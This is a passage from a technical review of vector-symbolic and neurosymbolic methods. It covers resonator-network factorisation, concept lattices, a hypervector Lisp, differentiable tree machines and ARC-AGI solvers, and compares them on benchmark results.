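which gives x = 1 for "striped" and y = 0 for "spotted". Smolensky's unbinding vectors do the same for correlated roles. The method requires linearly independent vectors, so it can't handle more attributes than dimensions. It also amplifies noise from outside the codebook, by a factor of 1.15 here and 3.2 if the cosine were 0.95. This is similar to the instability of exact unbinding with small Fourier components.

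Overlap matters less if two features rarely occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two features of a sparse autoencoder as

I = ρ · π · M.

Here ρ is the cosine between two features' directions, π is how often both features are active, and M is the average product of their strengths when both are active. Two features with a cosine of 0.5 have no effective interference if they are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams trained sparse autoencoders on the internal vectors of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and found that the more constrained designs reduced overlap mainly between features that were active together.

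This is encouraging for reconstructing a vector, but the membership test must also reject absent attributes. It can wrongly find "spotted" in the tiger's hypervector even if no animal in the table is both striped and spotted. Clarkson and colleagues leave the capacity of hypervectors with semantic content to future work, so their theory can't yet be used to predict how many learned attributes would fit.

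### Products with unknown factors

So far each attribute has had its own hypervector. An attribute such as "long red legs" could instead be the product

s = long⊗red⊗legs,

so that the system can build new attributes from old parts. Anyone who knows two of the factors can multiply by them to get the third. If all three are unknown, there is no direct way to calculate them. The product is nearly orthogonal to each of its factors, so comparing it with the codebooks reveals nothing. A guess with two correct factors and one wrong one is also nearly orthogonal to s, so it looks no better than a guess with none correct.

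A product vector can be factored by trying every combination of factors, but this becomes impractical as the number of combinations grows. *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization* (Kent, Frady and colleagues, 2019) points out that four factors with 100 possible values each have 100 million combinations. A table of all the products, at 10,000 bits each, would take about 125 GB. Such a table was practical for NVSA because it had only 6,600 possible objects.

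A resonator network searches without listing the combinations. It keeps an estimate for each factor, which starts as the sum of that factor's whole codebook, rounded to +1s and −1s. To update the estimate for the first factor, it does the following:

1. Multiply s by the current estimates of the other factors.
2. Compare the result with every vector in the first factor's codebook.
3. Add up those vectors, using the similarities as weights, and round the sum to +1s and −1s.

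It then updates the other factors in the same way and repeats. In symbols, with the first codebook as the columns of a matrix X and ŷ and ẑ as the other estimates, the update is

x̂ ← sign(X Xᵀ(s⊗ŷ⊗ẑ)).

The search starts with very little information. With 100 values per factor, each starting estimate has a cosine of about 0.08 with the correct value. Multiplying the product vector s by two such estimates gives a vector whose cosine with the correct third value is 0.08 × 0.08 ≈ 0.006, which is below the noise level of 0.01 for 10,000 components. The correct value therefore gets only slightly more weight than average. But if one estimate improves to a cosine of 0.5, the signal for the next factor rises to 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, four times the noise, and the estimates of the remaining factors can then improve quickly.

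Kent and colleagues compared resonator networks with six optimisation methods and found that the networks could handle far larger problems. The number of combinations the networks can search grows with the square of the dimension, D, so doubling D allows four times as many. With three factors, each codebook can then be only about 59% larger.

The search is not guaranteed to end. Kent and colleagues observed runs that repeated the same states forever and others that wandered without settling, although both were very rare on small enough problems. Errors in one factor also spread to the others, because each update uses the other estimates. Replacing X Xᵀ in the update with the least-squares method from the previous section ensures that the network stays at the correct answer once it gets there, and may help with correlated codebooks.

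Researchers restart failed searches. *Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners* (2026) restarts after 50 rounds, with some random estimates to add noise. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026) allows six attempts of 80 rounds each and defines capacity as the problem size at which only half of the trials succeed.

Noise is a more serious problem, particularly if s is one of several products in a sum. Yeung, Zakeri and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition*, tested this with 1,000 components, 10,000 combinations and 100 rounds. They added as much noise as one, three or seven other products would. The table shows the percentage of factors that each method identified correctly:

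| Factors | Method | Noise of 1 other product | 3 others | 7 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Resonator network | 100.0 | 95.7 | 56.5 |
| 2 | Best diffusion version | 100.0 | 99.3 | 69.0 |
| 3 | Resonator network | 99.5 | 79.5 | 25.6 |
| 3 | Best diffusion version | 99.5 | 88.5 | 51.0 |
| 4 | Resonator network | 59.6 | 33.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | Best diffusion version | 90.4 | 67.4 | 45.4 |

With four factors, each codebook has ten entries, so guessing would score 10%. At the highest noise level, the resonator network scored barely better than that. Alternating least squares scored higher, at 20.3%, although Kent and colleagues had found it inferior to the resonator network on clean products.

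Yeung and colleagues' diffusion method starts with noisy estimates of all the factors and gradually removes the noise. At each step it pulls every estimate towards its codebook and the product of the estimates towards s. It needs no training because the codebooks determine the formula for removing noise, and each step takes about as much computation as a resonator update. The method is the better choice for noisy products, but about half of its answers were wrong in the hardest cases.

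Changing the encoding can avoid most of the search. *FactorHD* (2025) reports that a resonator network failed at a million combinations in its tests, and adds a bundled term to the encoding that makes the factors easier to find. Sums of role–filler pairs, as in Rel-SAR, need no search. For the stork's legs, the sum would be length⊗long + colour⊗red + part⊗legs. These sums have more crosstalk, however, and adding several such attributes together again requires a separate tag for each.

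### Large and fragile lattices

The concept lattice has its own problem with size. A concept's extent determines its intent and vice versa, so there can't be more concepts than subsets of objects or subsets of attributes. The maximum is therefore

2^min(objects, attributes).

Some tables have the largest number of concepts possible for their size. One example has 20 objects and 20 attributes, where each object has every attribute except the one with its own number. Each selection of attributes picks out a different set of objects, so this table of 400 cells has 1,048,576 concepts. Adding a single cross, so that the first object also has the first attribute, halves that number.

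Sparse tables are much safer. Every intent except possibly the bottom one is part of some object's list of attributes. If no object has more than r attributes, there are at most

objects × 2ʳ + 1

concepts. With 100 objects and five attributes each, that is 3,201, however many attributes the table has in total. This helps explain why ImageNet100's sparse table gave a much smaller lattice than AwA2's.

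Even a small lattice can be sensitive to a single error. Suppose a network wrongly marks the penguin as flying. This changes only one of the table's 16 cells, but it makes the penguin's row match the sparrow's and shrinks the lattice from eight concepts to six. In the altered table, everything with wings flies, without exception, so a program that relies on the lattice would apply this false rule to every new bird.

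One remedy is to prune unreliable concepts. Sergei Kuznetsov's stability index measures how much a concept depends on particular objects. It is the share of subsets of the extent that still have exactly the same intent:

stability(A, B) = (number of subsets C of A with C′ = B) / 2^|A|.

The extent {sparrow, bat}, with the intent {wings, flies}, has four subsets. Only the full set has exactly those two shared attributes, so the concept's stability is 1/4. For {sparrow, penguin}, with the intent {wings, eggs}, both the full set and {penguin} have exactly the attributes in the intent, so the stability is 1/2. A program can keep only the concepts above a chosen stability threshold.

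Pruning may leave a set of concepts that is no longer a lattice, because it can remove the meet or join of two concepts that remain. Pruning by stability can also keep false concepts that come from wrong cells, because stability only measures the effect of removing objects. If a badly chosen cut-off marks 20 species of penguin as flying, the resulting false concepts can still be very stable.

Graded membership deals with uncertain cells more directly. Each cell contains a number between 0 and 1, so a reading that rises from 0.49 to 0.51 makes a small difference instead of creating a new cross. Order embeddings work similarly. According to *PHyCLIP* (2025), their meet takes the larger number in each position and their join takes the smaller.

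Graded tables can have even more concepts than binary ones. With 11 possible degrees from 0 to 1, four attributes allow up to 11⁴ = 14,641 different intents instead of 16. Computing meets and joins when needed is therefore more practical than listing the whole lattice. An exact implication such as "winged mammals fly" also becomes a matter of degree.

### Errors at the interface

Suppose a network fills in the table by reading each attribute with 90% accuracy, and a concept depends on five attributes. If the errors are independent, the network reads all five correctly only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Real errors often occur together, for example because a photograph is blurred, and this raises the figure to as much as 90%. If errors never occurred together, it would be 50%. To get all five right 90% of the time with independent errors, the network would have to read each attribute with 97.9%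 accuracy.

The lattice can repair some of these errors. If the network reads the bat as {wings, mammal}, the closure adds "flies" and restores the correct intent. But if the network adds the false attribute "eggs" and reads the bat as {wings, flies, eggs, mammal}, no animal in the table matches, and the result is the empty bottom concept. A designer who relies on closure should therefore prefer missed attributes to false ones, and set the cut-offs higher.

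Further errors accumulate when a program works through a structure in several steps. In *Hey Pentti, We Did It!*, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025) show how cleanup prevents this. They built a version of Lisp, a programming language in which both data and programs are nested lists, with Plate's holographic reduced representations. Lisp makes lists out of pairs. The function "cons" joins two items into a pair, "car" returns the first item, and "cdr" returns the second. In the vector version, these are

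cons(a, b) = normalise(L⊗a + R⊗b + φ),

car(p) = cleanup(L unbound from p),

cdr(p) = cleanup(R unbound from p).

L and R are fixed vectors for left and right, and φ marks the result as a pair instead of a single symbol. With these and a few other functions, the system can in principle carry out any computation, given enough memory.

In the illustration, the sparrow's intent could be the list (wings flies eggs), a pair with "wings" on the left and the rest of the list on the right. Each pair is a sum of three terms, so unbinding one side gives a vector whose cosine with the right item is at most about 0.58. Without cleanup, the cosine would shrink by this factor at each step, to about 0.58³ = 0.19 for the third item and 0.004 for the tenth, which is below the noise at 10,000 components. With cleanup, each step starts from an exact vector, so the tenth item is as clear as the first as long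 as every retrieved entry is correct.

This works only if the memory contains every part of every list, so the cons function adds both of its inputs to the lookup table. Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly acknowledge that each lookup compares the query with every stored vector, so lookup time is proportional to the number of vectors, whereas ordinary computer memory can usually go straight to an address. A follow-up, *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025), adds arithmetic with numbers encoded as products and uses a resonator network only to turn the results back into readable integers.

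Cleanup also discards graded information. Suppose a noisy vector has a cosine of 0.6 with "striped" and 0.5 with "spotted". The lookup table returns the exact vector for "striped", even if that choice is wrong, and later steps receive no indication that it was close. Similarly, the Lisp's equality test returns 0.8 × true + 0.2 × false for two vectors with a similarity of 0.8. Looking that up in a table that contained only "true" and "false" would turn it into a plain "true".

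A softer memory returns a mixture of entries instead of the nearest one. In a modern Hopfield network, each entry's weight is proportional to exp(β × similarity). If "striped" and "spotted" were the only entries, β = 10 would give them weights of 73% and 27%, while β = 100 would give "striped" almost all the weight. The lookup table is the limit as β goes to infinity. Such a network can have a very large capacity, but Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly found it unsuitable for a Lisp that keeps storing new items, because training it on a new item can damage the old ones unless the system keeps a backup of them all.

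A long chain of exact steps needs hard cleanup, or noise will build up. If there are only a few steps, soft cleanup is usually better because it keeps the probabilities until the final decision, as NVSA does with uncertain shades. However, graded scores can leak information that their labels don't describe. An easy compromise is to make no choice when the two best matches are too close, and to take another reading instead.

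## How far the cases generalise beyond their training data

Most of the seven cases have never faced a real test on inputs that differ systematically from their training data. The table shows where each one gets its discrete structure, where that structure sits, and which shifts the tests covered:

| Case | Source of the structure | Where it sits | Shift tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Given is-a pairs, learned bits | In the word vectors | None, since the test links follow from the training links |
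| FoCA-CBM | Given table of classes and attributes | In the training targets of an image network | None |
| Lattice hypothesis | Found, using a given attribute list | In a language model's vectors | None |
| NVSA and ARLC | Given rules (NVSA) or rules learned within a given template (ARLC) | Between perception and the answer | New combinations, more objects, new pairs of rule and attribute, larger numbers |
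| Layers with holographic binding | Given binding operation | In an output or attention layer | None |
| Arithmetic system and Hyperdimensional Probe | Given codebook and template | Beside a language model | Other problem types, new wording |
| DISCOVER | Found, using given roles | In a trained network's vectors | Pairs of filler and role hidden from the fit, but not from the network |

Most of the evidence comes from the Raven's puzzle solvers. The arithmetic system was meant to leave unfamiliar problem types to the language model, so testing it on them gives little evidence of whether the system itself can solve them.

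### Why a rule might carry over to new values

The main argument for binding is that it works the same way whatever it binds. Take bipolar hypervectors and a scene with two roles, agent and patient:

s = agent⊗John + patient⊗girl.

Multiplying s by agent⊗patient swaps the two people, because any vector multiplied by itself cancels:

(agent⊗patient)⊗s = patient⊗John + agent⊗girl.

This works for any two people, and a program can learn the rule from an example. If t is the swapped scene, then

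s⊗t = 2(agent⊗patient) + 2(John⊗girl).

The first term is the rule and the second is crosstalk. Suppose the program applies this vector to a scene with Mary as agent and Tom as patient and then unbinds the agent. The result is Tom plus three noise terms of the same size, so its cosine with Tom is about 0.5. Cleanup would easily find Tom, even though the rule came from a single example about two other people. Averaging over more examples would reduce the noise. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes Rasmussen and Eliasmith's early solver for Raven's puzzles, which found its rules similarly, by unbinding each panel from the next and averaging the results.

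An ordinary neural network layer comes with no such guarantee. It has separate weights for every component of its input, so it can swap John and the girl perfectly and still produce an arbitrary output for Mary.

The argument only covers rules that ignore content. A rule that turns "cat" into "cats" gives the wrong plural for "mouse". The system also has to choose which rule to apply, and a learned network may choose badly on unfamiliar input. Finally, the rules need the right vectors from perception. ARLC performed well on new pairs of rule and attribute, but it was given the true attributes. NVSA's vision network, using its original code, failed completely on new combinations.

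### Learning programs for trees

Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, built a trainable system around this argument. Their Differentiable Tree Machine (DTM) turns one tree into another, such as a sentence's syntax tree into a logical form. It stores each tree as a tensor product representation, with one role for each position. It uses the three Lisp operations from the previous section under simpler names. "Left" and "right" extract a branch, and "cons" joins two trees under a new root.

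A numbering scheme from the system's successor, which Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, makes the operations easy to follow. Here is "John loves the girl", with "the girl" as a single item:

| Node | Label | Node after "left" | Node after "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sentence | | |
| 2 | John | 1 | |
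| 3 | verb phrase | | 1 |
| 5 | loves | | 2 |
| 7 | the girl | | 3 |

"Left" keeps the even-numbered nodes and halves their numbers. "Right" keeps the odd-numbered nodes above 1 and halves their numbers, rounding down. "Cons" doubles the node numbers in both trees, then adds 1 to those in the right-hand tree. To get "the girl loves John", a program extracts "the girl", "loves" and "John", joins the last two into a new verb phrase, and joins "the girl" to that phrase. The same steps work for any words, and for a whole branch such as "the girl who lives next door".

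DTM has to discover such programs from pairs of input and output trees. At each step, a transformer chooses weights for the three operations, and the result is

w₁ · left(T₁) + w₂ · right(T₂) + w₃ · (cons(T₃, T₄) + new root label).

The weights add up to 1, and each T is a weighted mixture of the trees in memory. The result of each step also goes into memory, and the tree from the last step is the answer. By the end of training, almost all the weight at each step falls on one choice, so a person can read the steps as a program.

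One such program has 28 steps and turns logical forms into passive sentences, which need the extra words "was" and "by". DTM has no operation for inserting a word, but it learned to do so by taking the right branch of a tree that had none, which gives an empty tree, and then using "cons" to put the new word above two empty trees.

The table compares DTM with the best of four other networks, two of which were designed for trees. The figures are percentages of correct trees:

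| Task | Unseen words: DTM | Best rival | Unseen structures: DTM | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a coded series of lefts and rights | 94 | 66 | 93 | 74 |
| Active sentence ↔ logical form | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Passive sentence ↔ logical form | 100 | 0 | 100 | 19 |
| Active or passive sentence → logical form | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

The rivals all scored at least 99% on familiar kinds of input. The unseen structures had longer runs of adjectives and used new positions in the tree.

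The unseen words were adjectives, and DTM only had to move them from the input to the correct position in the output. Its operations do this automatically because they act on the roles and leave the fillers unchanged. A standard transformer chooses each output word from a fixed list, and training makes it less likely to choose any word that is never the right answer, so a test score of zero is not surprising. A network with a built-in way to copy words from its input would have been a stronger baseline.

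To separate the effect of the representation from that of the operations, Soulos and colleagues kept the tensor products but replaced the three fixed operations with matrices that DTM had to learn. Accuracy on unseen words was still 99%, because the learned matrices also acted only on the roles. Accuracy on unseen structures fell from 100% to 35%, probably because a learned matrix gets no useful training on tree positions that are empty in every training example.

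### Limits of the tree machine

DTM needs a role for every possible position, and the number of positions roughly doubles with each level of depth. Its successor, sDTM, stores only the filled positions, which together with a new way of summarising trees for the transformer cut the number of parameters from 72 million to 1 million. It also accepts plain sequences. Soulos and colleagues tested it on SCAN, an artificial task that translates commands such as "jump twice" into series of actions. The table gives the best of five runs, in per cent:

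| Test | Transformer | NQG | sDTM with parser | sDTM without parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of command | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Word seen in one training example | 8 | 100 | 99 | 87 |
| Word never seen | 0 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Longer sequences | 7 | 100 | 75 | 6 |
| New template | 100 | 0 | 95 | 98 |
| Very different combinations | 2 | 100 | 3 | 0 |

NQG is a hybrid in which a neural network helps learn a grammar. The last test keeps each word's frequency the same as in training but makes the combinations of words as different as possible.

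sDTM has no rival on words it has never seen. Its score on longer sequences depends on a parser that the researchers wrote for SCAN's output. Without the parser, sDTM did no better than a transformer.

The last row is a bigger problem for the argument about binding, because binding should make new combinations of familiar parts easy. The tree operations work on any combination, but a transformer still has to choose them, and Soulos and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer can bring its usual problems with generalisation into the system.

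sDTM had mixed results on two other tasks. One was to translate programs from one language to another. The training programs used only the variables x and y, and the test replaced x with z. sDTM got 61% of these right and transformers got 3%. The other task, GeoQuery, has real questions about geography and only about 500 training examples. sDTM scored 73% on familiar kinds of question and 20% on new templates, while a transformer scored 88% and 79%. Soulos and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from a dataset this small, but it is the only one of these tasks with natural language.

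### A hypervector solver for grid puzzles

In all these tasks, one set of rules covers the whole dataset. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) is harder because every puzzle has its own rule. A puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then draw the second grid for a new example. In one puzzle, the shortest stripe turns red and the tallest turns blue.

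Joffe and Eliasmith's solver, from *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, first divides each grid into objects, using one of six definitions of an object, such as touching cells of the same colour. It then gives each object hypervectors for its colour, centre and shape. It encodes a position (x, y) as Xˣ⊗Yʸ, using the same kind of powers as NVSA uses for numbers. A shape is the normalised sum of its cells' position vectors.

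The solver then searches for the simplest set of actions that turns the old objects into the new ones, using eleven hand-written operations such as recolour, move, fill and hollow. It narrows the search by comparing hypervectors. It matches each new object with the most similar old one, and tries only operations that change the property in which the two differ most.

Finally, a one-layer network learns which objects each action applies to, using only the examples in the puzzle. For the stripes, it learned a prototype vector that is more similar to short and tall stripes than to medium ones.

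The table shows how often the solver could reproduce all of a puzzle's examples, and how often it then solved the new grid:

| Puzzles | Examples reproduced (%) | New grid solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sort-of-ARC: move certain objects by one cell | 99.4 | 94.5 |
| 1D-ARC: grids with a single row | 92.9 | 83.1 |
| KidsARC: small puzzles with one example | 92.3 | 57.7 |
| MiniARC: 5×5 grids | 55.0 | 13.4 |
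| ARC-AGI-1, public training set | 48.8 | 10.8 |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | 33.5 | 3.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2, public evaluation set | 11.7 | 0.0 |

The solver doesn't train on any of these sets. It could reproduce the examples for a third of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, but it solved fewer than a tenth of that third. One of its operations can create any single-coloured object anywhere, so the solver can reproduce an example without capturing much of the rule.

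The solver's performance depends heavily on its fixed list of operations. On 1D-ARC, it scored 100% on puzzles about filling, hollowing and moving by a fixed distance. It has no operation for reflection, and it scored 12% on "flip" puzzles, where GPT-4 scored 70%. Joffe and Eliasmith call the fixed list the main limitation.

Graded similarity also caused some errors. On Sort-of-ARC, the solver got all the puzzles right when the rule depended on colour, but 89% of them when it depended on shape. The vectors for different colours are nearly unrelated, but those for an O and a U are similar, so the solver sometimes moved a U when it should have moved only Os.

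### Other systems on the same benchmark

ARC-AGI was still hard for most systems in 2025. The winner of that year's contest scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Much simpler systems than these also do better than the hypervector solver. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network at all, only an evolutionary search for short programs. At the other end of the scale, Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, had language-model agents write and test a program for each puzzle. The scores for the two largest models come from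 ARC Prize's *Results*:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervector solver | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Vakde: small transformer | 44 | 7 |
| Case and Danger: program search | | 13.3 |
| Frieder: agents that write programs | | 87.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 |

Differences in the puzzles the systems faced can't explain such large gaps between them. The small transformer had more to learn from because it trained on the public puzzles as well as the examples in the test puzzles. Case and Danger's search is a closer comparison because, like the hypervector solver, it looks for programs and relies on built-in ideas about grids. It solved 13.3% of the puzzles in the set where the hypervector solver solved none. So hypervectors aren't necessary for this kind of search, and a better list of operations or a better search may matter more.

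Case and Danger also combined their search with the winning neural network from 2025, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. This is some evidence for hybrids in general, but not for any particular vector representation.

### The case that ordinary networks are enough

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) discuss three abilities that once seemed to require symbols and argue that neural networks now show them. Their main question is how human minds work, but the argument also bears on whether AI systems need built-in structure.

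Language models show compositionality, which means combining familiar parts in new ways. For example, they can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination that is unlikely to have been in the training data. They also show productivity, the ability to produce and handle new structures. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 (2019) generated had a syntactic structure that matched no sentence in its training set. Large models can also learn from a few examples in a prompt.

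Fodor and Pylyshyn might reply that the networks have simply seen almost everything. Griffiths and colleagues accept that new architectures alone don't solve the problem, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data can still fail to generalise systematically. Meta-learning seems to help more. The network trains on many small tasks, each with its own examples and test, so it practises generalising from a few examples. Even small networks trained this way have learned to combine rules in new ways, without any binding operation.

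Griffiths and colleagues also point out that people aren't perfectly systematic. Most people struggle with deeply nested sentences, and their knowledge of the world interferes with their judgement of whether an argument is valid. A network that makes similar mistakes may be a better model of the mind than a flawless symbolic program, though an engineer would usually prefer the flawless program.

The case has limits, most of which its proponents acknowledge. Misspellings or a different tone can still change a language model's behaviour unexpectedly. Language models train on trillions of words, while people need perhaps 10 to 100 million. The training data also come from symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code, so symbols may still be essential even if nobody builds them into the network.

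The recent ARC results strengthen the argument. Griffiths and colleagues recommend ARC's grid-transformation puzzles as a test of symbolic ability, and the best general models now solve over 90% of them. But these results don't show that networks can do without symbols altogether, because Frieder's agents use a neural network to write symbolic rules as computer programs, which they then run.

Tree operations and large language models can both be successful because they address different problems. Soulos and colleagues deliberately compared only systems that learn each task from scratch, without large-scale pre-training, although NQG used some pre-trained word vectors. The case for built-in structure is strongest in this setting, when data are scarce and the designer knows which structure the task needs.

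### Separating the rules from the representation

When a hybrid generalises well, the credit could belong to its vectors or to the rules and attributes that its designers supplied. The DTM experiments on active sentences and logical forms come closest to separating the two:

| Representation of trees | Operations | Unseen words (%) | Unseen structures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor products | Supplied | 100 | 100 |
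| Tensor products | Learned | 99 | 35 |
| Ordinary learned vectors (best rival) | Learned | 0 | 10 |
| Plain symbolic trees | Supplied | Not tested | Not tested |

A model can generalise to unseen words if it keeps roles and fillers separate and its operations act only on the roles. Generalisation to unseen structures depends mostly on the operations supplied to the model.

The missing comparison is in the last row. A program made of "left", "right" and "cons" would generalise just as well on plain trees, so the vectors aren't needed to run it, though they may be needed to find it. With 28 steps and three operations, there are over 20 trillion possible sequences, even before choosing which trees to use. DTM searches them by gradient descent, which needs mixtures of operations and trees. When Soulos and colleagues forced it to pick a single operation at each step during training, its accuracy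 was zero, even on familiar inputs. On this evidence, continuous vectors help DTM learn the program, and the discrete operations help the program generalise. However, a current language model might write the program directly, which would make the vectors' help with learning less important.

The same question applies to the puzzle solvers, ARLC and NVSA. ARLC uses the same rules for all attributes, and these would carry over just as well if it stored the values as ordinary integers. NVSA's success with more objects than it saw in training is better evidence for the representation, because its hand-written rules played no part. A sum of hypervectors has no fixed number of places, so a third object can be added without changing the format. But a vision network with a separate set of outputs for each position might have done equally well.

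A fair test would start from one of these solvers and change one thing at a time:

- **Remove the hypervectors.** Keep the same objects, attributes and rules, but store them as ordinary records and probabilities. If the score stays the same, the hypervectors were not responsible for it.
- **Remove the rules.** Keep the hypervectors, but let a general network learn what to do with them. If it still handles new values, the representation deserves much of the credit.
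- **Share the labels.** Train an ordinary network with the same attribute labels and the same amount of data. If it catches up, the advantage came from the extra supervision.

Joffe and Eliasmith's solver would be a good place to begin, because it already keeps its eleven operations separate from its vectors. Each version should also be tested on several kinds of distribution shift. If Soulos and colleagues had tested only on unseen words, the operations they supplied would have seemed to make almost no difference.
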